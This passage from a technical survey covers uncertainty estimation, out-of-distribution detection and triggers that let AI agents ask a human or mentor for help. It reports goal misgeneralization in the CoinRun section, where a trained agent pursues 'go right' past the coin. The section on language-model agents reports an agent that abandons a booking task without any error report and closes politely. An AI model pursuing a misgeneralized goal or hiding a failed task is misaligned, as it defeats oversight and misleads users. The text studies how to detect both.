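This average is an integral over a space with one dimension for each network weight, often millions, and nobody can compute it exactly for an ordinary network. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) divides the usual approximations into sampling and optimisation. Sampling methods move through the space of weights so that, in the long run, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a very accurate sampling method that simulates a particle sliding over the surface of the distribution. Drawing 720 usable samples for a small image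 classifier took the computation of more than 60 million ordinary training passes through the data. They offer the method as a research tool, not for practical use.

### Dropout and variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, often a separate bell curve for each weight, and training finds the member of the family closest to the posterior by maximising

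average fit to the data − divergence from the prior

Using a simple family of distributions limits how closely the approximation can match the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues found that the posterior had a complicated shape and appeared to have several peaks, and they expect a single bell curve to miss many good solutions.

*Diverse Randomized Value Functions* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to pessimism in offline reinforcement learning. It keeps a variational posterior over only the last layer of each value network and lowers the value estimates according to the spread of samples from that posterior. If the earlier layers supply the right features, exact inference over the last layer gives the penalty that Jin and colleagues derived for linear models.

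Dropout requires even less computation. It switches off randomly chosen units during training so the network relies less on any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) showed in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that this training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. A designer can therefore leave dropout on after training, run the same input through the network several times and use the variation in the outputs as a measure of uncertainty.

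Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that this spread need not narrow as data accumulate. Training with dropout minimises an average loss, and copying every example a thousand times leaves the average unchanged. The trained weights and the dropout rate therefore stay the same, and so does the spread.

The spread of a dropout network's outputs need not shrink with more data, as a network with a single weight w shows. Suppose dropout multiplies w by 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every recorded reach is worth 5. Training minimises the average of (w − 5)² and (0 − 5)², so w becomes 5, and the output is 5 half the time and 0 otherwise. The standard deviation is 2.5 whether the network has trained on one recorded reach or a million, whereas the standard error of an average keeps shrinking as trials accumulate. An agent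 that used the dropout spread could keep penalising an action, or asking about it, long after it had enough evidence.

Osband and colleagues call their result "somewhat contrived", since real data sets rarely grow by exact duplication. Later versions of dropout tune the dropout rate to the data, which improves the approximation, but with no guarantee of how fast.

Their other objection concerns variational methods that learn values. Suppose approaching a table earns nothing and leads to a reach worth 5, give or take 3. The value of approaching is then also 5, give or take 3. Many methods train a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ towards an independent target with mean μ′ and standard deviation σ′, using the squared error:

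expected loss = (μ − μ′)² + σ² + σ′²

The loss is lowest when σ is 0, so training removes all uncertainty about approaching the table. An agent that subtracted its uncertainty only when choosing an action would therefore not penalize the approach, even if the inference at each step were otherwise exact.

Osband and colleagues instead add the output of a separate, fixed random network to that of each ensemble member. The trainable part learns to cancel the random part where there are data, but elsewhere the random parts keep the members' predictions different. Each member also learns from its own targets, so uncertainty about the reach carries back to the approach. For linear models with Gaussian noise, this procedure produces exact posterior samples if the designers also add suitable noise to the data.

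### Near-exact inference

The samples that Izmailov and colleagues collected allow a partial test of whether a better approximation would solve the problem. Averaging over the samples gave more accurate predictions on familiar images than a deep ensemble of 50 networks did. The samples were also slightly better than an ensemble at telling the CIFAR-10 training photographs from unfamiliar images. Their AUROC was 0.857 for CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs, and 0.881 for the house numbers in SVHN, compared with 0.853 for the ensemble on both. A specialised detector based on distances between internal features reached 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on SVHN. The Bayesian score was the confidence of the averaged prediction, which mixes both kinds of uncertainty, so the test did not isolate disagreement among the samples.

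When the test photographs were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted, the Bayesian average was the least accurate method in the comparison. At high levels of corruption, even a single ordinary network was more accurate.

These samples may not represent the posterior perfectly either. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalysed them and found that accuracy differed between sampling runs by up to 8% on some corruptions, far more than it varied within a run. The runs had apparently explored different regions of the posterior.

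### What the prior treats as unfamiliar

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, avoid the doubt about sampling by studying infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible. Such a network is equivalent to a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which a formula called the kernel, k(x, x′), sets how closely the values at two inputs go together. After training,

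variance at x = k(x, x) − reduction due to related training inputs

The term k(x, x) is the variance before any data arrive. This variance and the reduction both depend on the kernel, which comes from the network's design and the prior over its weights.

Under the popular RBF kernel, inputs are less related the farther apart they are. With a length scale of 1 and one noise-free training example, the standard deviation is 80% of its maximum at a distance of 1 from that example, and practically at its maximum at a distance of 3. Uncertainty under this kernel is therefore a reasonable sign that an input is unfamiliar.

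The kernels of common networks behave differently. In a network built from ReLUs, the usual units that pass on positive signals and block negative ones, without any added constants, multiplying the input by 100 multiplies the output by 100. If the training data fix the output for a photograph of a table, they also fix it for a version 100 times as bright, however strange that version looks. The output for an all-black image is 0 before any training, so the posterior has no uncertainty about it either. Most networks do have added constants, but D'Angelo and Henning found related faults in them. The variance before training differs between inputs, and the two could not relate the kernel to any measure of distance.

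In one test with handwritten digits, exact inference for an infinitely wide ReLU network assigned lower uncertainty to a picture of clothing than to a digit. The comparison used the clothing picture with the lowest uncertainty and the digit with the highest, so it does not show how common such reversals are. On small two-dimensional problems, near-exact sampling for networks of ordinary width gave similar patterns of uncertainty.

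A simpler thought experiment shows that epistemic uncertainty is distinct from unfamiliarity. A learner considers only two functions, which differ at every input. Once it has enough data to identify the right one, it has no epistemic uncertainty about any input, even one far from the data. A coffee robot whose only hypotheses were "the owner lets me push anything aside" and "the owner lets me push nothing aside" would be certain that it may push vases aside after pushing one mug with permission. That certainty would be justified if one of the hypotheses had to be true, but neither describes an owner who cares about vases and not about mugs.

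Designers can choose priors that make a network uncertain far from its data. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine units behave much like the RBF kernel on small problems, though they expect the link between the kernel's uncertainty and the density of the data to weaken badly in high dimensions. Such priors can also reduce accuracy. On data from a periodic function, a periodic prior gave an average squared test error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic prior gave confident predictions even far outside the training range, because it implies that the pattern continues there.

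Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, trace the Bayesian average's poor accuracy on corrupted images to the prior as well. In the standard set of handwritten digits, some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. The weights on these pixels are always multiplied by zero, so the data don't affect them and their posterior equals their prior. If noise later lights up those pixels, the network multiplies them by random weights and passes the result on. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights sets these weights to zero, so the noise has no effect. The same reasoning applies to any combination of inputs that stays constant during training. With the heaviest pixelation of CIFAR-10 images, the Bayesian average was right 44% of the time and the ordinary network 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than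 5% better on clean images.

These results measure accuracy, but a cautious agent may benefit from the opposite behaviour. If the weight attached to a vase keeps its prior spread, the robot's value estimates disagree as soon as a vase appears, much as the unused vase feature kept the penalty large in the linear case. A network that had set the weight to zero would give the reach the same value as if the table were clear.

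Izmailov and colleagues explain that deep ensembles cope better with corrupted images because each member sets such weights to zero. But setting them to zero also stops the members from disagreeing about the vase. Without the penalty on large weights, these weights would keep their random starting values, and the members could disagree.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior with little variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. It improved accuracy under most of the shifts they tested, though ordinary training still did better on images with altered contrast. For the coffee robot, however, this prior amounts to assuming that vases don't matter. The right choice of prior depends on whether a new feature is more likely to be noise or a hazard, and the training data contain no evidence about that.

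Failures of approximation and failures of the prior therefore need different remedies. A better algorithm can fix dropout's spread, which fails to narrow although the true posterior would. An infinitely wide ReLU network that is certain about a strange input already does exact inference, so more computation can't fix it. Comparing an approximation with near-exact samples won't reveal a bad prior either, since the samples share it. To fix the prior, designers have to decide in advance which inputs should count as alike. As D'Angelo and Henning point out, the available methods for writing such decisions into a prior need a list of inputs on which to enforce them, which is much like training on unfamiliar examples.

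### Networks that output their own uncertainty

Evidential learning trains one network to output a distribution over possible probabilities, without computing a posterior over weights. For a yes/no question, the network might output 7 units of evidence for "yes" and 3 for "no", giving a best guess of 70% with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Outputs of 70 and 30 give the same best guess with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass per input, but the network has to learn during training how much evidence to report.

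Bengs and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) that minimising an ordinary loss does not teach this. A calculation with squared error shows the difficulty. Let p be the true probability of "yes", m the network's best guess and v the variance it reports around that guess. If training scores every probability in the reported distribution against the answer and averages the results,

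expected loss = p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + v

Any variance the network reports adds to its loss. With p = 0.7, the outputs 7 and 3 give an expected loss of 0.229, while 70 and 30 give 0.212. Reporting more evidence always lowers the loss, whether the network has seen one relevant example or a thousand. This is the same collapse that Osband and colleagues found in value learning.

If training scores only the best guess, v drops out of the formula and the network scores equally well whatever uncertainty it reports. Designers can add a term that discourages large amounts of evidence, but the reported uncertainty then depends partly on the strength of that term. Bengs and colleagues conclude that most methods have such settings, which make the epistemic uncertainty they report largely arbitrary.

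They also describe a 2021 proposal to train a second model to predict how far the first model's loss exceeds the best achievable loss. In the formula, that excess is (m − p)². To calculate it, the designers must know p(1 − p), the part of the loss due to chance, which they can't work out from a single answer to each question.

### Learning from repeated answers

A second, independent answer to the same question does reveal it. Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, train a model to predict such pairs. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 50% for a large group of questions. If every question in the group is a fair coin toss, both answers will be "yes" 25% of the time. If half the questions have a 99% chance of "yes" and the other half 1%, both will be "yes" 49% of the time. The general relation is

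average of p² − (average of p)² = average squared error of the model's probability

where the averages run over questions to which the model gives the same prediction. The result is 0 for the coin tosses and 0.24 for the mixed group.

The title refers to a model that is allowed to see the first answer before predicting the second. For coin tosses, seeing the first answer doesn't help. In the mixed group, a first "yes" raises the best prediction for the second answer from 50% to 98%. If seeing the first answer improves a model's prediction, the model lacked information it could have learned. An ordinary loss works here because it scores pairs of answers, which appear in the data.

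If the predictions for pairs are calibrated, the estimated variance equals the model's average squared error over the questions that receive the same prediction. Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the true probability is three or more standard deviations from the model's guess for at most one in nine of those questions.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz et al., 2024) extends the idea to the whole distribution. A model is higher-order calibrated if the distribution it reports matches the actual spread of true probabilities among the questions that receive that report. When such a model reports "99% or 1%, equally likely", half of those questions have a 99% chance of "yes" and the other half have a 1% chance. The aleatoric uncertainty it reports then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those questions. Two answers per question are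 enough to get the variance right, but entropy also depends on higher powers of p, so estimating it well takes more answers.

Both guarantees are averages over questions from the same source as the training data. An owner could label every clear table many times without ever labelling a vase, and a model that reported no uncertainty about vases would still be perfectly calibrated on the owner's data. Collecting independent answers also makes labelling more expensive, and many data sets have only one answer per input.

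### Epinets and ERSAC

Epinets get an ensemble-like spread from one network without expecting the loss to supply it. A base network computes the average prediction, and a small extra network, the epinet, takes the base network's internal features and a random vector z:

value(s, a, z) = base(s, a) + learned(features, a, z) + fixed(features, a, z)

Each draw of z acts as one ensemble member. The fixed part is a random function, as in the ensembles of Osband and colleagues. Training also attaches a random vector c to every recorded step and shifts the step's target by an amount that depends on c and z, so different draws learn from slightly different data.

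ERSAC, an offline method by Chenreddy and Delage, uses an epinet to obtain its set of plausible values. They warn that training with the basic loss can collapse this set to a single estimate, which fits the argument of Bengs and colleagues, so the method needs regularisation. The agent's uncertainty therefore depends partly on the fixed function and noise its designers choose. An epinet also misses whatever the base network's features fail to capture.

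If the epinet is linear in z, the values of all actions follow a joint bell curve, and the set of plausible values is an ellipsoid around its centre. For a policy that gives the actions probabilities π, the worst case in the ellipsoid is

average value − radius × √(πᵀ Σ π)

where Σ describes how uncertain each value is and how the errors go together. Suppose a policy picks two actions with equal probability, each value has a standard deviation of 2, and the radius is 1. The penalty is 2 if the two errors always agree and 1.4 if they are independent. It is 0 if one estimate is too high by the same amount that the other is too low. SAC-N, which takes the lowest estimate for each action separately, makes no such distinction.

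Chenreddy and Delage tested several kinds of sets on recordings from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies. The table gives average scores for landing a simulated spacecraft, where a random policy scores 0 and a reference policy 100. The policies that made the recordings averaged 89.

| Method | 1,000 recorded steps | 10,000 steps | 100,000 steps | Seconds per training epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
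| SAC-N | 69 | 93 | 98 | 0.35 |
| Ellipsoid from an ensemble | 97 | 101 | 104 | 0.56 |
| Ellipsoid from epinet samples | 97 | 100 | 107 | 0.60 |
| Ellipsoid computed directly from the epinet | 97 | 102 | 106 | 0.10 |

Most of the improvement over SAC-N came from the ellipsoid, since an ensemble with the same kind of ellipsoid scored about as well as the epinets. The direct epinet's main advantage was speed. On an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, all the methods scored between 74 and 79 with 1,000 recorded steps, below the 90 scored by the policies that recorded those steps.

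Chenreddy and Delage also tested the ensemble versions on two small tasks with tables of values. They report gains of up to 75% over SAC-N when data are scarce. In a river-swimming task with recordings from risk-seeking policies, the score rose from 37 to 66 with an ellipsoid, a gain of about that size. The average over all three kinds of recording policy rose from 47 to 60, or 28%.

The direct epinet outscored SAC-N on each of five Atari games, by a wide margin on Seaquest (49 against 33) and Hero (58 against 38). It also scored highest of all the methods on those two games, but it led the next best method by only 2 points on each, with standard deviations of 5 or 6 over three training runs. CQL or IQL, which do not use ensembles to measure uncertainty, scored highest on the other three. All these tests measure the reward an agent earns, so they do not show whether the epinet's uncertainty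 was highest where its value estimates were most wrong.

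## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure disagreement among models that fit the same data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector tries to identify more directly whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. It gives each input a score, which designers can use to decide when an agent asks for help. Researchers have developed most of these detectors for image classifiers, as additions to an already trained network. They usually report a detector's AUROC for distinguishing unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.

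### Confidence, distance and density

The simplest detectors use the classifier's confidence. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of them:

confidence(x) = max over classes c of p(c | x)

An input counts as unfamiliar when the model's confidence is low. Some variants use the entropy of the probabilities or the largest logit instead, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the plain version remains competitive even on recent benchmarks.

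Distance-based detectors use the network's features φ(x), the numbers in its last layer before the logits. The Mahalanobis method averages the training features of each class c to get a centre μ_c, and estimates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features usually vary. An input's score is its distance from the nearest centre:

distance(x) = min over classes c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

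If the features vary independently, a deviation of 1 in one feature adds 0.01 to the score when that feature's standard deviation is 10, but 100 when it is 0.1.

The formula resembles the penalty that Jin and colleagues derived for linear models, but their matrix sums over the recorded data, while Σ averages over it. Adding more data of the same kind therefore shrinks the penalty but leaves the distance about the same. The distance measures how unusual an input is, not how much the learner could still find out about it.

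Density models learn the probability density p(x) of the training inputs without using class labels, and flag any input to which they assign a low density.

### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Confidence reflects how easily the classifier can choose among the classes it knows, and distance reflects whether the input produces unusual features. Either score can be normal for an input unlike anything in the training data.

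They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, and it classified 95% of them correctly. When they then used the Mahalanobis method to detect photographs of dogs, its AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The training task had not required the network to learn how cats and dogs differ. A coffee robot that had learned only to tell mugs from coffee tins might similarly represent a vase as a mug.

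Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues took four classifiers trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, and gave each an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. The oracle had an advantage over real detectors, which never see the unfamiliar images in advance, but it still could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder data sets. Li and colleagues call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. This claim is slightly too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses.

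The Mahalanobis method also did worse than the oracle because it gave weight to features irrelevant to the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful combinations of features, the method's AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations. With one of the networks, a choice that helped on one data set also made detection worse on others.

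A classifier can be unsure about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a classifier may be unsure which label to give even when the image is familiar. Using confidence to tell such photographs from unfamiliar ones gave an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Across 14 models, thresholds on confidence-based scores that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a threshold set the same way accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from another collection, which is no better than random scores would do.

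Some of these errors matter less than others to a cautious agent. If a classifier handles sentences from a new source well, the agent does not need to ask for help with them. It may be worth asking about a photograph with two possible labels, even though it is familiar. The failure on the dogs is more serious, because the classifier can only label them wrongly.

### Proposed remedies

Li and colleagues argue that ensembles and Bayesian methods do not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs. As familiar data accumulate without limit, the posterior settles on one setting of the weights and epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They tested this by using a Bayesian last layer on top of a network's fixed features to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data increased, detection got worse and its performance approached that of a single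 ordinary network.

The argument assumes that the data determine every weight, but in the study by Izmailov and colleagues, the data did not determine the weights on pixels that were always black. A coffee robot whose network has a feature for vases can likewise stay uncertain about them. But if the network represents vases as mugs, more experience with mugs will make the robot confident about both.

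Larger models trained on more data learn more of the relevant features, but the improvement with scale is slow. Even with the largest model that Li and colleagues tested, which was trained on images from across the internet, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on a difficult ImageNet test. The best of six real detectors performed worse than the oracle at every model size.

Designers can also show the network examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. One version, outlier exposure, trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks with new classes, but made the classifier more than 10% less accurate on altered versions of familiar images. Another version adds a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network then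 assigned bottles and cans to that class, but often not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. The extra class thus works for the kinds of unfamiliar inputs that its designers anticipated.

Density models seem better suited to the task, since they describe the training distribution itself. But the probability that an input is unfamiliar depends on two densities:

odds that x is unfamiliar ∝ p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

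A density model of familiar inputs estimates only the denominator of the likelihood ratio between unfamiliar and familiar inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model with the correct centre flags inputs far from 0 in either direction and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred on −1,000 fits the familiar data badly, but it gets 0.92 because it treats larger inputs as more unfamiliar. Its advantage depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie. If they were centred on −2, its AUROC would be 0.08, while the correct model would still get 0.86.

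Li and colleagues found a similar pattern with real images. As they deliberately made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Detection also failed when they used the training loss of a diffusion model, the kind that generates images, as the score.

### When detection can be learned

The bell curves also show why better algorithms can't entirely remove the difficulty. No single ranking of inputs reaches an AUROC of 0.92 both when the unfamiliar inputs are centred on 2 and when they are centred on −2, and the familiar data contain no information about which case applies.

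Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) generalize this kind of argument in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, comes arbitrarily close to the best available detector for every permitted combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. They prove that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, so a theory of OOD detection cannot cover every possible distribution, as a theory of ordinary supervised learning can.

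Because familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the right threshold also depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose that 10% of familiar tables and all unfamiliar ones are dimly lit. If half of all tables are unfamiliar, flagging every dim table misclassifies 5% of tables, while flagging none misclassifies 50%. If only 1% are unfamiliar, flagging every dim table misclassifies 9.9%, while flagging none misclassifies 1%. Training data from familiar tables are the same in both cases, so collecting more won't help choose between the two rules.

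Some of the impossibility results hold even without overlap. Fang and colleagues show that detection in this setting is learnable with standard fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it guarantees little for realistic amounts of data.

Their positive results cover narrower settings, such as images whose content and style both differ clearly from the training set. They conclude that designers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that some detection problems are learnable only in a weaker sense, in which no single amount of data is enough for every case. It also gives algorithms for the learnable problems. Useful detectors are still possible under these theorems,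 but they need assumptions about what the unfamiliar inputs will be like.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, a small change that matters a great deal is hard to detect. The agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when the coin was placed at random, the trained agent often skilfully avoided the obstacles, passed the coin and went on to the end of the level. It had learned to go right, which earns the same reward in training as getting the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

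More varied training can prevent the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in later tests. This requires training levels in which "go right" and "get the coin" lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a method that finds and uses such levels without knowing the wrong goal in advance, but notes that designers may need other assumptions if no such level is available before deployment.

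Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether asking for help could fill this gap. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the far right. The mentor was a second agent, trained with the coin in random places. They ran the first agent on 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins and let it hand control to the mentor for single steps.

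They began with five triggers based on the agent's action probabilities:

- the probability of its most likely action
- the logit of that action
- the probability of the action it actually chose
- the logit of the chosen action
- the entropy of all the probabilities

They set each threshold at a percentile of the scores from training levels. With any of the five triggers, the agent did better than it did without help, even when it rarely asked. The triggers did not differ significantly. But the agent usually asked at the far right wall, where the coin had been in training. It rarely asked when it passed the coin, because its policy was to go right and a coin in the middle of the level didn't make it uncertain.

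Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a central point and scores new inputs by their distance from it. They applied it to the raw images and to the agent's features. The feature-based version did better than the five triggers, while the image-based version did only slightly better than them. The coin takes up very few pixels, so larger differences between levels may have obscured its position. The feature-based version asked for help throughout the level, but Trinh and colleagues found no connection between its requests and the appearance of the coin.

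Requesting help at random, with the same probability at every step, clearly beat all five triggers based on action probabilities and did about as well as the better version of Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because many came early, when the mentor could still guide the agent to the coin.

Two more triggers, trained directly on the test levels, show how much better a trigger could be. They serve only as upper bounds, because designers normally have no access to the test conditions. Both did far better than every other trigger, and better even than the mentor playing alone. The table shows how often they led to a request for help.

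| Input to the trigger | Requests with the coin present | Requests with the coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | 11.4% | 0% |
| The agent's features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

With the trigger that used raw images, the agent asked for help only when the coin was present. With the trigger that used the agent's features, it asked less often when the coin was present than when it was absent, and it tended to ask near ledges. Many coins in the test levels were on ledges, so the mentor's help was often useful there. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin at all. If so, the coin's move cannot be detected from those features, just as the features of the airplane, cat and truck classifier hardly distinguished dogs from cats.

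The evidence for this is indirect. Once the trigger had learned to ask for help at ledges, further training may have done little to make it use information about the coin, even if the features contained some. It may have learned a shortcut, as the agent did. Training a classifier to predict the coin's position from the features would test this more directly.

### A follow-up with permanent handovers

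Plaut, who worked on the CoinRun study, reports results from a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues. In the new version, once the agent asks for help, the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level. The baseline decides at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand the whole level to the mentor.

The two best methods, MaxProb and Heuristic, were simple and only moderately successful. With MaxProb, the agent asks for help when the probability of its most likely action falls below a threshold, and with Heuristic, it asks at random at each step. An ensemble and Deep SVDD did not beat the baseline. Plaut suggests that researchers developed OOD detectors for more obvious changes than a small yellow object in a new place.

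Heuristic ignores what is on the screen, but it is still more likely to ask for help in longer levels. If the agent asks with a probability of 1% at each step, the mentor will have taken over by step 50 in 39% of levels and by step 500 in 99%. An agent that collects the coin finishes the level early, while one that misses it keeps playing, so the mentor takes over more often when the agent has missed the coin. MaxProb may have benefited in a similar way. In the earlier study it asked mostly at the right wall, and a mentor that keeps control can go back from there to the coin.

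Both explanations depend on the wrong goal being harmless. Reaching the wall in CoinRun doesn't harm the agent, so it can still complete the level if it asks for help late. But a coffee robot that asked for help only after working for a long time would already have broken the vase. Plaut therefore warns that Heuristic's success may not carry over to agents whose wrong goal does harm, and proposes a version of the game in which the agent dies at the wall.

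### Triggers across 19 environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including maze puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. In each environment of its benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), the agent has mastered the training tasks and then faces different ones, with a mentor who can do them. The designers of a trigger for asking for help see neither the mentor nor the new tasks in advance.

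The score of a method includes the cost of help:

score = reward − α · (average reward per step) · (number of steps taken by the mentor)

Danesh and colleagues average the results over values of α up to 1. At α = 1, an agent that hands over every step earns about nothing.

Danesh and colleagues choose each threshold by simulating the test in advance. A weakened agent, trained on only a few tasks, takes the place of the real agent. The real agent, which does well on the training tasks, acts as the mentor. This worked fairly well. In most environments, though not in CoinRun, a perfect choice of threshold would have improved the results very little. However, they had excluded environments where they could not make the simulation realistic enough.

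No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at random, with the probability chosen in the same way as the thresholds, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. If all the methods were equally good and chance decided each result, the luckiest method would still come first in about three environments, so the results give little reason to prefer any one method in a new environment. However, triggers based on the agent's action probabilities or logits did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments.

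Danesh and colleagues also trained triggers directly on the test tasks, as Trinh and colleagues had done. These did substantially better than the usable methods in 10 of the 19 environments, so the main weakness of the usable triggers seems to be what they compute rather than where designers set the thresholds. In 15 environments, the test-trained triggers did better when they received the raw observations as well as, or instead of, the agent's internal features and action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this as a sign that an agent trained only to do a task by itself does not acquire uncertainty information that a trigger can easily use. The CoinRun result appears to be a clear example of this common problem.

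### Activation distance in language-model agents

Language-model agents can also fail without an obvious sign. A customer-service agent may stop before changing a booking, report no error and close with a polite message. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested whether a distance-based detector can find such failures in simulated airline and retail tasks, where the final state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded.

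Their detector reads the model's activations h, the numbers inside its final layer, just before each action. It compares them with the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations in successful runs:

distance at a step = √( average over all dimensions of ((h − μ)/σ)² )

The score for the run is the largest distance at any step. This is a simplified version of the Mahalanobis method that uses one centre and ignores how the dimensions vary together. It needs examples of success but not of failure.

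Naagarajan and Streif compared the detector with rules that need no model of the agent, such as counting its steps. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

| Score | Both domains | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | 0.787 | 0.783 | 0.794 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.585 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 | 0.740 | 0.456 |
| Distance between text embeddings | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.612 |
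| Another language model as judge | 0.433 | 0.417 | 0.521 |

Activation distance scored highest everywhere, but on the airline tasks it was barely better than counting steps. Naagarajan and Streif report a significant advantage over transcript length and text embeddings, but not over the number of steps, the strongest trivial rule. The 95% intervals for activation distance and step count overlap, partly because only 64 of the 660 runs succeeded. After they removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC of activation distance fell to 0.679. For failures without any tool error, it was 0.624, with an interval from 0.523 to 0.720.

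The activations were more robust than the text embeddings to a change in which language model played the customer. With a different model, the AUROC of the text embeddings fell from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of the activations rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

Rare failures are a problem here too, as they are for the robot triggers. With a threshold that flags 10% of successful runs, 25% of alarms are correct if one run in twenty fails, and 6% if one in a hundred does. These figures imply that the detector catches about 63% of failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using it to decide which runs people should review first.

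A help trigger would also have to fire before the agent gives up. On the retail tasks, the step with the largest activation distance matched the labelled point of failure in only 12% of failed runs, while always choosing the last step matched it in 96%. The 96% is not evidence that the last step is the right time to ask for help, because most of these labels mark, by convention, the point where the agent gave up. In a larger set of runs, only 11% of failures contained an action that verifiably put the goal out of reach. In the others, the agent simply stopped.

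## Confidence in language models

Designers can measure a language model's confidence without an ensemble or an out-of-distribution detector. The simplest measure is token probability, the probability the model gives to each token it writes. If one token settles the answer, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, designers can use the maximum softmax probability, as with image classifiers. For longer answers, designers can multiply:

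probability of an answer = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token n)

Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. Twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%, less than a single token at 50%. Averaging over the tokens avoids that problem, but different wordings of the same answer still split the probability between them. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A low probability may therefore mean that the model has many good ways to answer or that it has no good answer.

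A high probability can mislead too. *When are likely answers right?* finds that methods that search for the most probable text, such as beam search, often produce more probable answers, fewer of which are correct. Optimising against value estimates has a similar effect.

Semantic entropy deals with the problem of wording. The designer samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups:

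semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) · log₂ p(group)

Suppose a language model answers the same question ten times, giving "Washington" five times, "George Washington" three times and "Jefferson" twice. Counted as three answers, these have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Grouped by meaning, they split eight to two, and the entropy is 0.72 bits. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports that confidence computed from the meanings of sampled answers is well calibrated on open-ended questions for base models, which have only learned to predict text. Its theory predicts this when the model can easily estimate, before it starts writing, how its answers would divide among the possible meanings. The drawback is that the model must answer each question several times.

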